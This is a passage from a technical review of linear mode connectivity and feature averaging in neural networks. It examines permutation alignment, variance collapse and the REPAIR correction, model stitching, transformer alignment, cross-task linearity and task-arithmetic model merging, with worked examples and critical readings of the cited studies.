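$P$ appears twice, so the effect of moving one neuron on the objective depends on where the others go. Moving B's neurons $k$ and $l$ to positions $i$ and $j$ contributes the overlap between A's outgoing weights at $i$ and $j$, multiplied by how strongly $k$ and $l$ are active together. This is a quadratic assignment problem. The textbook version places factories at sites so that those with heavy traffic between them are close together. Such problems are NP-hard, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that minimizing the product is NP-hard too.

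The conclusion holds even though a sum can be easier to minimize than one of its terms. If A's features and B's outgoing weights are all zero, only the quadratic term remains, and that term is general enough to encode the travelling salesman problem.

Weight matching over all layers is also NP-hard, but each one-layer step is an ordinary assignment problem, in which every possible pairing has its own score and an exact solution can be found quickly. For the product, each one-layer step is still a quadratic problem, even when the neighbouring layers are fixed.

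Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, propose an objective that is easier to minimize. They fix the ordering of the layer below and choose the current layer's ordering to minimize the size of $(W_A - W_B) H_A$, the weight difference applied to A's features. The unknown ordering appears only once in this objective, so minimizing it is again an ordinary assignment problem. They report that this method consistently beat plain weight matching across a range of learning rates, on networks with three hidden layers trained on MNIST with SGD.

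### Why weight matching works without bringing the weights close

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that the two networks' weights are not close together after weight matching, which suggests that the method does not work by making $W_A - W_B$ small. They also estimated what the barrier would be if A and the reordered B were close enough for the slope and curvature of the loss at the endpoints to predict it.

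| Network and dataset | Reduction in weight distance | Actual loss barrier at the midpoint | Barrier predicted from slope and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.035 | 2.96 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 0.167 | 7.52 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | −0.183 | 0.93 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 20.3% | −0.033 | 0.036 |

A negative barrier means the loss at the midpoint is lower than the average loss at the endpoints. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the prediction is wrong by a factor of at least 45, so the endpoints are not close in any sense relevant to the loss.

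Activation matching doesn't seem to make its factor small either. Jordan and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between paired neurons. Ignoring differences in their means, two signals of equal variance with that correlation are only 23% closer than uncorrelated ones.

Ito and colleagues present their finding as a correction to Zhou and colleagues. The finding is evidence against the idea that matching works by shrinking a factor, but it doesn't affect Theorem 1, which requires only that the product be zero. Ito and colleagues also explain how the product could be small while both factors stay large.

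They decompose each weight matrix into singular vectors:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

The matrix measures how much of its input lies along each direction $v_i$, multiplies that amount by the singular value $s_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. Ito and colleagues trained ten networks from different seeds and found nearly identical singular values in the hidden layers. Reordering neurons can't change these values anyway. It only changes the directions, and Ito and colleagues prove that weight matching is equivalent to maximizing

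$$\sum_{\ell,i,j} s_i^A s_j^B\, \big(u_i^A \cdot u_j^B\big)\big(v_i^A \cdot v_j^B\big),$$

where B's vectors are the reordered ones. Pairs of directions with large singular values carry the most weight in this sum, so the method aligns those first and may leave the many small ones unaligned. The small ones still contribute to the distance between the weights, which is why it falls so little.

But directions with small singular values have less effect on the outputs. Ito and colleagues found that the features entering a hidden layer lie mostly along the directions with large singular values. A weight difference confined to the other directions would barely change the layer's output for these features, so $(W_A - W_B)H_A$ and $(W_A - W_B)H_B$ would both be small. Their difference, $(W_A - W_B)(H_A - H_B)$, is the product in the commutativity condition, and it would be small too.

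But the measured alignment is modest. Even the leading directions scored only about 0.2 for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, where 1 is perfect, compared with almost zero without matching. If both sides of the matrix align equally well, that is a cosine similarity of about 0.45 on each side. The explanation is plausible, but it's not obvious that so little alignment is enough for such a low barrier. Activation matching gave similar results, and Ito and colleagues think it works for the same reason.

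Aligning the leading directions of two networks' weights can't be the only way to get a low loss barrier between them. *Git Re-Basin* also includes the straight-through estimator, which searches for the ordering of units with the lowest loss at the midpoint between the two networks. Ito and colleagues used a later version of this method and got barriers of 0.06 for VGG-11 and 0.12 for ResNet-20, even though the distance between the weights did not fall at all and the alignment of the leading directions stayed below 0.04. When they aligned two networks, B and C, separately to a third network, A, weight matching left a lower barrier between B and C than the straight-through estimator did.

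### Why training would produce networks that can be aligned

Zhou and colleagues offer a partial answer in their appendix. A low-rank matrix sends many directions to zero, so if $W_A$ has low rank, many different feature differences satisfy $W_A(H_A - H_B) = 0$, and it should be easier to find an ordering of B's neurons that produces one of them. The same applies if the features have low rank. Zhou and colleagues show that trained weights and features have approximately low rank, and that the weights of a widened ResNet-20 are much closer to low rank at the end of training than after one epoch. This fits the failures of matching that Ainsworth and colleagues saw in narrow networks and in networks early in training.

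The argument makes it more likely that a suitable ordering exists, but doesn't prove it. It also doesn't address spawned networks, which satisfy both conditions without reordering.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a result that starts from training. They consider networks with one hidden layer in the mean-field regime, where the layer is very wide and SGD takes very small steps. The neurons' weights then evolve almost independently, like random draws from one distribution that is the same for every run. Two large samples from the same distribution can be paired so that the partners are close, and optimal transport theory (the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost) gives the rate at which they get closer as the samples grow. For any tolerance, a wide enough pair of networks, trained with small enough steps, has with high probability an ordering for which

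$$\big|\,\alpha f(x; \theta_A) + (1-\alpha) f(x; \theta_B) - f(x; \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B)\,\big| \le \text{tolerance}$$

for almost every input and every $\alpha$. This is approximate LLFC with $c = 1$ at the output. The standard assumptions include a bounded activation function, which excludes the ReLU, though Ferbach and colleagues note that they can relax this.

The proof for deeper networks requires the neurons in each layer to have independent weights. This is true at random initialization, but nobody has shown that it still holds after training in deep networks. The proof also requires very wide layers. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the first hidden layer needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-m_0}$ neurons, where $m_0$ is the number of inputs. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, a tolerance of 0.1 requires $10^{784}$ neurons, ignoring constants. The exponent for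 each later layer is the required width of the layer before it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable if the weight vectors spread over all directions. If the vectors concentrate near a low-dimensional space, the exponent shrinks, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' point about low rank. In the MNIST experiments, lower-dimensional weights tended to go with lower barriers, although the pattern was less clear at the highest learning rate.

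LLFC also seems to arise differently in trained networks than in these proofs. In the induction for deep networks, the hidden features of A, the reordered B and every network between them stay close to one common vector. That is nearly the trivial case of LLFC, in which A and B have the same features. Paired neurons with a correlation of 0.4 are far from that case, so in such networks the differences between the features must cancel in the product. The optimal transport argument doesn't explain why they would.

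## Measurements in networks trained from scratch

Zhou and colleagues measured how close trained image classifiers come to LLFC, using pairs of networks that they had connected by either spawning or permutation alignment.

| Network | Dataset | How the pair became linearly connected |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 neurons | MNIST | Spawned at initialization |
| VGG-16 and ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Spawned after 5 of 160 passes through the data |
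| ResNet-50 | Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) | Spawned after 14 of 90 passes |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 neurons | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Activation matching, weight matching or the straight-through estimator |
| ResNet-20 at 32 times normal width | CIFAR-10 | Weight matching |

The wide ResNets came from Ainsworth and colleagues, who had needed the extra width to reach a zero barrier. These networks use layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, instead of the usual batch normalization, which rescales each neuron across a batch of inputs.

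The permutation experiments exclude VGG-16 because alignment did not make pairs of VGG-16 networks linearly connected. Including these pairs, which still had a barrier after alignment, could have shown whether features agree less as the barrier grows.

### Cosine similarity and its two baselines

For each test image and layer, Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the interpolated network's feature and the average of A's and B's features, with $\alpha$ at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. They plotted one minus this similarity, averaged over the test set, so 0 means the directions match. They describe the results as "close to 0" across layers, architectures, datasets and values of $\alpha$, but show the values only in plots.

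The claim that LLFC holds in "nearly all the layers" implies some exceptions, which the text does not identify. The main plots of Zhou and colleagues also leave out some layers, showing 11 of the 16 in VGG-16 and, for the spawned ResNet-20, six of the nine blocks plus the output layer.

A small value on these plots can mean a noticeable angle, because one minus the cosine grows with the square of the angle. A value of 0.01 corresponds to 8 degrees, and 0.05 to 18 degrees.

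One baseline is the cosine similarity between A's feature and B's. It was not close to 1, which rules out the trivial case of identical features.

However, a network can easily score below this baseline without averaging features. Suppose A's and B's features have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the baseline is 0.40. A midpoint network that kept A's feature would score 0.11, because A's feature is closer to the average than to B's. At $\alpha = 3/4$, a network that kept A's feature would score 0.02. The evidence for averaging therefore comes mainly from the midpoint, and from scores that are small in absolute terms, not just smaller than the baseline.

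The other baseline is a set of independently trained pairs that are not linearly connected. At the midpoint, the scores of connected pairs were negligible compared with the baseline's. The plots for this test cover only the later layers of ResNet-20, for spawned pairs and wide aligned pairs.

This comparison shows that the measure can detect a failure of LLFC. But the neurons of the independent pairs are in unrelated orders, so it would be surprising if their features averaged. The design therefore establishes that LLFC and LMC occur together in image classifiers tested on the same kind of images they were trained on. It doesn't show whether feature averaging causes the flat error curve or alignment causes both. The error bars show variation across test images for a given pair, not variation between pairs.

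The results for the straight-through estimator are more informative than those for activation matching, because activation matching builds in some agreement between features, while the straight-through estimator only minimizes the loss. With the straight-through estimator, Zhou and colleagues still found that averaging the weights of the fully connected networks also averaged their features, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

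### A stricter test at the output

If LLFC held exactly at the last layer, the interpolated network would predict the same class as the averaged logits on every input, whatever the value of $c$. Comparing predictions therefore tests the direction of the logits regardless of their scale.

Kiss and colleagues aligned 50 pairs of ResNet-20s at 16 times normal width and compared averaging their weights with averaging their logits on CIFAR-10. They chose the mixing coefficient for each method on one part of the test set and measured accuracy on the rest.

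| | After 60 of 250 passes | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks (A, B) | 89.97%, 90.01% | 94.95%, 94.97% |
| Averaged weights | 91.27% | 95.16% |
| Averaged logits | 92.37% | 95.79% |

Exact LLFC would make the last two rows identical. After full training, averaging the weights gives only about a quarter of the improvement that averaging the logits does. The two methods' predictions must differ on at least 0.6% of the images, and probably on more, because images that only one method gets right partly cancel those that only the other gets right. Even 0.6% is large relative to the 5% of images that each network gets wrong. So LLFC holds only approximately at the output of these networks, and it fails on some of the images where averaging the logits helps.

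Kiss and colleagues also measured an angle that seems to contradict LLFC more strongly. As the weights move from A towards B, the logits move away from A's logits, and the angle is between this movement and the direction from A's logits to B's. With $c = 1$, the angle would be zero, but near A it was far from zero.

But a large angle here is compatible with proportional features. Suppose that for some input A's logits are $(10, 0)$ and B's are $(10, 2)$. A tenth of the way from A to B, the average is $(10, 0.2)$. If this average is $c = 1.05$ times the interpolated network's logits, those logits are $(9.52, 0.19)$. The change from A's logits is mostly shrinkage, and it is at an angle of 68 degrees to the direction from A's logits to B's, even though LLFC holds exactly. Kiss and colleagues find that, a tenth of the way along, the logits are roughly a constant multiple of A's. The angle is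 therefore good evidence against $c = 1$, but the accuracy gap is better evidence against proportionality.

### Shrinking activations

Cosine similarity ignores length, so Zhou and colleagues measured the scale separately. They projected the interpolated feature onto the average and divided the length of the projection by the length of the average. If LLFC holds, this ratio is $1/c$. They report that the ratio was close to 1 "in most cases" and again show the values in plots.

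This seems hard to reconcile with the loss of variation, or *variance collapse*, that Jordan and colleagues found in averaged networks. They measured the variance of each neuron's activation over a batch of training images, summed the variances over the layer, and divided by the mean of the same sums for A and B. In the final layers of aligned VGGs on CIFAR-10 and aligned ResNet-50s on ImageNet, the variance at the midpoint was less than a tenth of that mean, and it was even lower without alignment.

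Averaging features does lower their variance, but only by a limited amount. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the summed variances of a layer in the two networks, and let $k$ be the summed covariance between paired neurons. If the midpoint network's features were exactly the average, the ratio that Jordan and colleagues measured would be

$$\frac{(v_A + v_B + 2k)/4}{(v_A + v_B)/2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{v_A + v_B}.$$

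Alignment pairs neurons that respond similarly, so $k$ should be positive and the ratio should be at least one half at any depth. A ratio below one tenth therefore rules out LLFC with $c = 1$ in those final layers. If the features kept the right direction and only shrank, $c$ would have to be at least 2.2.

The two sets of measurements don't contradict each other, because they come from different kinds of pairs. The aligned ResNet-50s still had a barrier of 76%, while Zhou and colleagues selected pairs without a barrier. Their aligned networks were also less prone to collapse, because one kind had only three hidden layers and the other was very wide and had layer normalization. Layer normalization resets the overall size of the activations at each layer, so uniform shrinkage can't build up with depth.

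Cosine similarity can also fail to detect variance collapse. If the features shrink uniformly towards zero, the cosine stays at 1 but the scale ratio falls. If they shrink towards a mean far from zero, both measures can stay close to 1. Suppose the averaged features for two images are $(11, 9)$ and $(9, 11)$, and the midpoint network produces $(10.1, 9.9)$ and $(9.9, 10.1)$. The cosine similarity is 0.996 and the scale ratio is 0.99, yet 99% of the variance is gone. The next layer receives almost the same input for both images and may well confuse them, so the barrier can be high even when the cosine similarity is high.

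This is a realistic concern because activations after a ReLU are never negative, so their means are usually above zero. The baseline partly addresses it. If A and B shared a large mean, their features would be nearly parallel, and Zhou and colleagues found that they were not. But A's mean could also differ from B's, and the midpoint network could then reproduce the average of the two means and little else. Subtracting each neuron's mean over the dataset before computing the cosine would show whether the match extends beyond the means.

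### Restoring the variance

Jordan and colleagues' correction method, REPAIR, adjusts the neurons of the interpolated network one at a time (in convolutional networks, one channel at a time). It rescales and shifts each neuron's pre-activation $X_\alpha$ so that

$$\mathbb{E}[X_\alpha] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[X_A] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[X_B], \qquad \operatorname{std}(X_\alpha) = \alpha \operatorname{std}(X_A) + (1-\alpha)\operatorname{std}(X_B).$$

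In the first layer, the midpoint neuron already has the right mean, but its standard deviation is too small unless A's neuron and B's are perfectly correlated. If their correlation is 0.4 and their variances are equal, the midpoint neuron has to be multiplied by $1/\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 1.2, to correct the standard deviation.

The correction makes first-layer neurons vary as much as they do in A and B, which is more than the average of A's and B's neurons varies. It therefore does not simply bring the network closer to LLFC with $c = 1$. The larger variation presumably suits the next layer, whose weights come from networks that learned to work with activations of that size.

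When added to alignment, the correction removed 60% to 100% of the barrier across a wide range of architectures and datasets. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it left a barrier of 1.5%. Rescaling and shifting single neurons can't create information about the input, so the averaged network must still have carried most of the information needed to tell images apart, but in a signal too faint for later layers to use. This fits the idea that the features keep roughly the right pattern while they shrink. But the correction uses a separate scale and shift for each neuron, which is much more flexible than the single factor $c$ in the definition of LLFC.

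### Checking weak additivity and commutativity

Zhou and colleagues also tested the two conditions of Theorem 1 directly. Both tests use only the weights and activations of A and B and never run the interpolated network, so they check the theorem's assumptions separately from its conclusion. They compare the two sides of each equation by a normalized distance,

$$\operatorname{dist}(x, y) = \frac{\|x - y\|^2}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

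This distance is squared, so a difference of 10% of the vectors' length appears as 0.01.

The distance for weak additivity, taken at the worst value of $\alpha$ for each test image, was negligible in spawned pairs and much smaller than in independently trained pairs. The plots cover the fully connected network on MNIST and the last six convolutional layers of VGG-16. Aligning independently trained pairs also brought the distance close to zero, in fully connected networks and in wide ResNet-20s. Alignment therefore removes most of the sign conflicts between paired neurons, or at least the large ones.

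For commutativity, they measured the distance between $W_A H_A + W_B H_B$ and $W_A H_B + W_B H_A$. They left out the first layer, where the condition holds automatically. Within ResNet-20's blocks they measured only the first convolution, and the plots omit some blocks. By the one-layer error formula, the midpoint network's error is a quarter of $(W_A - W_B)(H_A - H_B)$, while the correct pre-activation is half of $W_A H_A + W_B H_B$. Ignoring biases, the relative error is therefore about half the square root of the distance, so a distance of 0.01 means a 5% error in that layer.

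Zhou and colleagues found that the commutativity distance was negligible compared with the distances between the two weight matrices and between the two sets of features. They take this as confirmation of commutativity. But part of the gap is expected, because the product of two moderate differences is small. If the weights and the features each had a normalized distance of 0.5, and the two differences were unrelated, the commutativity distance would be roughly 0.08.

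If both distances were 1.5, the same calculation would give about 1.1, and the value could be negligible only if the two differences cancelled in a way that unrelated ones do not. Independently trained pairs are probably in this situation, since Ito and colleagues found that weight matching barely brings the weights closer. Spawned pairs may be nearer to the moderate case.

Zhou and colleagues also compared connected ResNet-20 pairs with independently trained ones, and the commutativity distance for the connected pairs was again negligible in comparison. A sharper control would multiply a connected pair's weight difference by a random feature difference the same size as the real one, to show how much of the agreement depends on a relation between the weight and feature differences.

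### Stitching A's layers onto B

Zhou and colleagues also tried *model stitching*, feeding an image through the first $\ell$ layers of A and passing the resulting feature to the remaining layers of B. Researchers normally train a small adapter layer between the two parts, but Zhou and colleagues left it out. They used only spawned pairs and measured the error rate on the test set.

| Spawned pair | Error of A and B | Lowest stitched error | Highest stitched error |
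|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.90%, 1.77% | 1.92%, after the third layer | 2.69%, after the first layer |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.87%, 7.10% | 6.88%, after Conv 5-2 or Conv 5-3 | 11.84%, after Conv 3-1 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.69%, 8.58% | 8.99%, after Block 3-3 | 13.35%, after Block 1-3 |

(Conv 3-1 is the first convolution in VGG-16's third group of layers, and Block 1-3 is the third block in ResNet-20's first group.)

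The stitched networks' error rates are far below the 90% expected from random guessing. In VGG-16, every stitch from Conv 4-2 onwards gave an error rate between 6.88% and 7.07%, within the range of the two original networks.

But the paper's claim that the error rates "closely resemble" those of A and B overstates the similarity for the other layers. Stitching VGG-16 after Conv 3-1 raised the error by about two thirds. In ResNet-20, every stitch except the last raised it by roughly two to five percentage points. These increases don't identify the layers where LLFC is weakest, because stitching tests something different. Conv 3-1 is also one of the layers missing from the main cosine plots for VGG-16.

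Stitching works perfectly if B's next layer gives the same output on A's features as on B's own, so that $W_B H_A = W_B H_B$. If A's next layer also gives the same output on both sets of features, commutativity follows. But commutativity can hold without these equalities. In the earlier single-neuron example of commutativity, B's weights give 5 on A's feature and 3 on B's own. A pair can therefore satisfy LLFC and still fail at stitching.

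The test adds evidence, which LLFC alone would not provide, that B's later layers can largely use A's features in spawned pairs. This may be because the two networks share a starting point. Testing aligned pairs, which share no training, would have helped check this explanation.

### Independently trained transformers

Zhou and colleagues left tasks other than image classification to future work. For transformers, Theorem 1 offers less guidance. Their attention layers decide how much each token (a piece of text or image) draws on every other by multiplying a *query* vector for one token by a *key* vector for the other, and the weights that produce both vectors differ between A and B. If $Q$ and $K$ are the query and key matrices of one attention head, averaging them separately gives

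$$\frac{Q_A + Q_B}{2}\cdot\frac{(K_A + K_B)^\top}{2} = \frac{Q_A K_A^\top + Q_B K_B^\top}{2} - \frac{(Q_A - Q_B)(K_A - K_B)^\top}{4}.$$

The last term has the same form as the one-layer error, but it involves two weight differences instead of one weight difference and one feature difference. The scores then pass through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. Neither weak additivity nor commutativity covers that step.

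Theus and colleagues nevertheless reached low barriers by aligning several parts of the transformer. They reorder the neurons in each feed-forward layer and the attention heads in each attention layer. They also apply a single rotation throughout the network to the *residual stream*, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The rotation leaves the network's function unchanged because, once the surrounding weights have absorbed a few constants, the normalization step depends only on a vector's length.

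They choose these changes by comparing activations, by comparing weights, or by *learned matching*, which starts from the weight-based solution and then trains the alignment to lower the task loss. Like the straight-through estimator, learned matching directly optimizes for low loss, so it should produce a low barrier if it works. The loss barrier doesn't show whether the hidden features also average. The straight-through results on fully connected networks suggest they might, but those networks are small and have no attention.

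How far two transformers can be aligned also depends on how they represent word order. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares two common methods. Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed vector for each position to the input and leaves the attention layers unchanged. The opposite change to a head's keys can then undo any invertible change to its queries. Rotary encoding, which many recent language models use, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. This rotation sits between the query and key matrices, so a change cancels only if it commutes with the rotation.

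For a head with 64 dimensions, the permitted query and key changes shrink from 4,096 free parameters to 64. Tran and colleagues report that whether linear connectivity appears, and how much it varies, depends crucially on the encoding. They too define connectivity by the loss barrier, so their result concerns LMC and does not establish LLFC in transformers.

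## Measurements in models fine-tuned for different tasks

The networks compared so far learned the same task. People often merge networks that started from the same *pretrained* model, which was trained on a large general dataset. Each network then went through *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on a narrower task. Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that averaging the weights of such networks also averages their features, even if each network learned a different task.

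Let A and B start from the same pretrained weights $\theta_0$, with A fine-tuned on one dataset and B on another. They satisfy *cross-task linearity* if, for inputs from both datasets, at every layer and for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1,

$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) \approx \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B).$$

Unlike LLFC, this definition has no scale factor $c$, so the features have to match in length as well as direction. It also applies to inputs that one of the two networks never saw during fine-tuning. But it doesn't specify how close the features must be to count as "approximately equal".

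### The first tests, and the role of pretraining

Zhou and colleagues began with small networks. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, then fine-tuned four copies on digits rotated by 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees respectively. They also trained a ResNet-18 on five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned four copies on other groups of five. Each set of four copies gives six pairs.

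They used the same measures as for LLFC. One minus the cosine similarity was close to 0 at all three values of $\alpha$, although A's and B's features clearly differed. The length ratio was close to 1. The measured values again appear only in plots.

One experiment varied the ResNet-18's pretraining from 0 to 20 passes through the data, with fine-tuning fixed at 10 passes, to test how much the shared start matters. With no pretraining, the copies share only their random initial weights. As pretraining got longer, the directions matched more closely and the length ratios clustered around 1. How long fine-tuning lasted mattered much less. A slight departure appeared after the first pass, with no clear trend in length afterwards.

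Further experiments varied the tasks, using groups of ImageNet classes. Replacing some of the fine-tuning images with pretraining images improved the match between the weight-averaged model's features and the average of A's and B's features. Making A's and B's fine-tuning data more alike barely changed it. So the property weakens when pretraining is short or unlike the later tasks, but it can hold even when A's and B's tasks are quite different. The replacement experiment doesn't isolate the effect of similarity to pretraining, though, because fine-tuning on familiar images probably also changes the weights less.

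### Why features might average near a shared starting point

Zhou and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on curvature. Let $f(\theta)$ be a single number that the network computes, such as one entry of a feature. Near $\theta_0$, it is roughly a constant plus a slope term plus a curvature term. Subtracting the average of $f(\theta_A)$ and $f(\theta_B)$ from the interpolated network's value cancels the constant and the slope, which leaves

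$$f(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha f(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha) f(\theta_B) = -\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}(\theta_A - \theta_B)^\top H (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \text{higher-order terms},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $\theta_0$. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the size of $H$, the main term is at most $\frac{1}{2}\alpha(1-\alpha)\lambda_{\max}\|\theta_A-\theta_B\|^2$. So features average well if the function is flat enough around the pretrained weights and fine-tuning leaves A and B close together.

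The theorem assumes that $f$ has three derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks wherever a neuron switches on or off. The theorem is also useful only if A and B are close enough to $\theta_0$ for the higher-order terms to be small.

A test of the theorem used ResNet-20s fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with different settings. The product of curvature and squared distance explained about 90% of the variation in the departure from the average, compared with 78% for curvature alone and 84% for distance alone. But $f$ in this test was the loss, and all the networks were fine-tuned for the same task, so the result is indirect evidence about features in networks fine-tuned for different tasks.

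The formula also implies that any smooth network satisfies cross-task linearity if fine-tuning changes it little enough. Halving the distance between A and B roughly halves the difference between their features but quarters the departure from the average. On the plotted scale of one minus cosine, the baseline falls about fourfold and the departure about sixteenfold. We would therefore expect a small departure relative to the baseline after light fine-tuning, even without any special structure.

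However, this can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning is not simply too small for curvature to matter. If features changed exactly linearly on the way from $\theta_0$ to A, the slope at $\theta_0$ would be enough to reconstruct A. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had earlier tried such reconstructions, which performed worse than the real fine-tuned models. Zhou and colleagues reply that cross-task linearity is only approximate, which is a fair answer because a curve can stay close to a straight line and still start with a different slope.

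### Different abilities, averaged features

Cross-task linearity describes the network whose weights lie between those of A and B. It doesn't require A and B to be alike, so it can hold even when they were trained to do different things.

Suppose network A learned digits rotated by 22.5 degrees and network B learned digits rotated by 90 degrees. Given a 6 rotated by 22.5 degrees, A might correctly output logits of $(4, 0)$ for the classes 6 and 9, while B outputs $(0, 6)$. If cross-task linearity holds exactly, the midpoint network outputs the average, $(2, 3)$, and classifies the 6 as a 9.

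The midpoint network can therefore lose much of its ability even when its features are exactly the average of A's and B's. By the convexity argument, its loss is still at most the average of A's and B's losses, but B's loss on A's task can be very high. Exact feature averaging also does not show that A and B solve their tasks in the same way.

### Averaging several fine-tuned models

The simplest merging practice is to average networks fine-tuned on one task with different settings, such as different learning rates. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*, a 2024 survey, reports that such networks usually satisfy LMC. The average is often more accurate and robust than its members. For $k$ networks, the corresponding statement about features is

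$$f^{(\ell)}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \theta_i\Big) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k f^{(\ell)}(\theta_i).$$

As in the two-network case, this makes the averaged network equivalent to a logit ensemble at the output layer, but only one network has to be run.

Zhou and colleagues averaged every set of three networks from 20 vision transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet, giving 1,140 sets. Across these sets, the accuracy of the averaged network was linearly correlated with that of the ensemble. This correlation is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of features, because if averaging the weights exactly averaged the features, the two accuracies would be identical for every set. In transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the averaged network's features had nearly the same direction as the mean of the individual networks' features, and the ratios of their lengths were close to 1.

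This comparison also used a stricter baseline, the similarity between the averaged network's features and each member's. That similarity should be higher than the similarity between two members because the average lies between them.

The derivation of the equation for $k$ networks from results about pairs relies on a conjecture that the property is transitive, meaning that if it holds for A and P, and for P and B, then it holds for A and B. This can't be true of networks in general. Suppose a network computes $w_2 w_1 x$ for positive $x$. Let P be the pretrained network, with weights $(1, 1)$, and let A and B be fine-tuned versions with weights $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. The output changes linearly between P and each fine-tuned network. But the midpoint of A and B has weights $(1.5, 1.5)$ and outputs $2.25x$, while A and B both output $2x$. Transitivity may hold approximately for real fine-tuned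 networks, but that needs to be measured.

### Adding and subtracting task vectors

*Task arithmetic* merges fine-tuned networks using the differences between their weights and the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. For network A, the difference $\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0$ is called its *task vector*. Adding the task vectors of A and B to $\theta_0$, each multiplied by a scale $s$, often produces a network that can do both tasks. Cross-task linearity implies the following relation between the networks' features.

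1. The merged weights $\theta_0 + s(\tau_A + \tau_B)$ are the midpoint of $\theta_0 + 2s\tau_A$ and $\theta_0 + 2s\tau_B$. With $s = 1/2$, those two points are A and B themselves, so the merged network is their plain average.
2. If the property holds between those two points, the merged network's features are approximately the mean of theirs.
3. If $s$ is at most 1/2, each of the two points lies between the pretrained network and A or B. Applying the property again gives

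$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\theta_0 + s(\tau_A + \tau_B)\big) \approx f^{(\ell)}(\theta_0) + s\,\Delta_A + s\,\Delta_B,$$

where $\Delta_A$ is A's feature minus the pretrained network's feature, and $\Delta_B$ is the same for B.

For example, suppose an input's feature is $(2, 2)$ in the pretrained network, $(6, 2)$ in A and $(2, 4)$ in B. With $s = 0.4$, the merged network produces $(3.6, 2.8)$, which retains both changes at 40% of their original size.

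Zhou and colleagues tested the second step on two sizes of vision transformer fine-tuned on eight image datasets, and on T5, a language model fine-tuned on six text datasets. Directions nearly matched compared with the baseline, and length ratios clustered around 1. It is unclear how hard the test was, because the main text's formula puts the merged network at $s = 0.4$, but the notation in the plot captions puts it at $s = 0.2$. If curvature is the main source of error, the error at 0.2 would be a quarter of the error at 0.4.

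Averaging A's and B's features can give a network both abilities only if the later layers can use the mixture. One experiment tested this by averaging the features after the ninth block of a vision transformer and passing the mean to the remaining blocks of the pretrained network. The resulting network performed comparably on both tasks, whereas passing on features from only one fine-tuned network gave only that network's ability.

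Subtracting a task vector tends to remove an ability. Here the pretrained network is the midpoint of $\theta_0 + s\tau_A$ and $\theta_0 - s\tau_A$. If the property holds along this line, then

$$f^{(\ell)}(\theta_0 - s\tau_A) \approx f^{(\ell)}(\theta_0) - \big[f^{(\ell)}(\theta_0 + s\tau_A) - f^{(\ell)}(\theta_0)\big].$$

Zhou and colleagues reversed the change that fine-tuning made to the features of a larger vision transformer, working directly on the features after block 19 and leaving the later blocks unchanged. As $s$ grew, accuracy on A's task fell sharply, while accuracy on the pretraining task stayed nearly constant. Reversal requires more of the property than interpolation does, because $\theta_0 - s\tau_A$ lies on the opposite side of the pretrained network from A. After a ReLU, the property must fail if the subtraction would make a feature negative.

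Linearity also doesn't explain why adding B's task vector leaves A's task mostly undisturbed. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed *weight disentanglement* as the necessary condition. It requires the merged network's output to be a sum of parts, one per task vector, with each part equal to zero on inputs from other tasks. Zhou and colleagues derive the sum from cross-task linearity and transitivity, but the parts they derive are generally not zero on other tasks' inputs. Their derivation also assumes that linearity holds far beyond the fine-tuned networks, out to 2.7 times each task vector when eight are added at $s = 0.3$.

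### Nearest to the right expert

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SE-Merging*, studied features in that setting, with eight image tasks and a scale of 0.3. For each test image, they measured the distance between the merged network's feature and the features of eight "experts", each of which was the pretrained network plus 0.3 times one task vector. In the deepest layers, the nearest expert was almost always the one for the image's own task, compared with one time in eight by chance.

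This result is compatible with averaging, even though an average should not favour one expert, if a task vector changes features most on its own task. Suppose that on one of A's images the full changes are $\Delta_A = (4, 0)$ and $\Delta_B = (0, 1)$. With only these two task vectors, the merged feature is 0.3 away from A's expert and 1.2 away from B's. The result therefore supports a weaker version of weight disentanglement, in which a task vector's effects on other tasks are small instead of zero.

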